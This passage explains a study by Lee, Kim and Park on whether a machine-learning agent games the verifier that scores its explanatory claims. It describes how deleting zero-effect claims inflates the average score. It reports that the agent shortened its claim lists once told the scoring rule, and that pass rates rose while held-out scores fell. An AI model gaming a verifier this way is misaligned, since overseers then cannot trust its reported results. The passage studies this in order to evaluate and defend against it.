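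Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, designed a stress test around this difficulty. Their agent builds small machine-learning systems and explains its choices. The verifier tests each claim by reversing it. For example, if the agent says that a certain input matters, the verifier removes that input, retrains the system and measures the drop in accuracy. The score is the average drop over all claims, so the agent can raise it just by deleting claims that produce no drop. If four of eight claims are true and give a drop of 0.02 each, while the other four give none, the score is 0.01. Deleting those other four raises it to 0.02.

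Before looking for such gaming, Lee and colleagues measured how much the verifier influenced the search:

pressure ratio = average of (weight × verifier score) / standard deviation of the task accuracy

In the configuration they had been using, the ratio ranged from 0.007 to 0.089 across the six tasks. The verifier contributed so little compared with ordinary differences in accuracy that the agent had almost nothing to gain from gaming it. Lee and colleagues warn that finding no gaming under these conditions is uninformative.

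Lee and colleagues then increased the verifier's weight until the ratio reached 63.7 on one task, and the agent still did not shorten its lists of claims. To find out whether it could, they explained the scoring rule in the prompt and asked for fewer claims. The lists became 18 to 35 percent shorter on four of the six tasks, which showed that the loophole existed but the search had not found it. They attribute this largely to their set-up, in which the feedback left out the number of claims and no run had more than 38 proposals. They do not count the result as evidence that the verifier is robust.

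The pressure ratio can also mislead, because it uses the average size of the verifier's contribution. A verifier that gave every proposal the same high score would have a high ratio without changing any choice. Lee and colleagues therefore also report how often the verifier changed which system the search selected. At the highest weight, it did so in 72 percent of runs.

When the agent could test claims with the verifier before submitting them, the share of tested claims that passed on a credit-scoring task rose from 40 to 50 percent, but the verifier's score on held-out data fell from 0.034 to 0.016. An evaluation that reported only the pass rate would have recorded an improvement. Some of the fall may be an artefact of the scoring rules, because they cap the measured drops for systems with few inputs and the agents with access to the verifier had built smaller systems.
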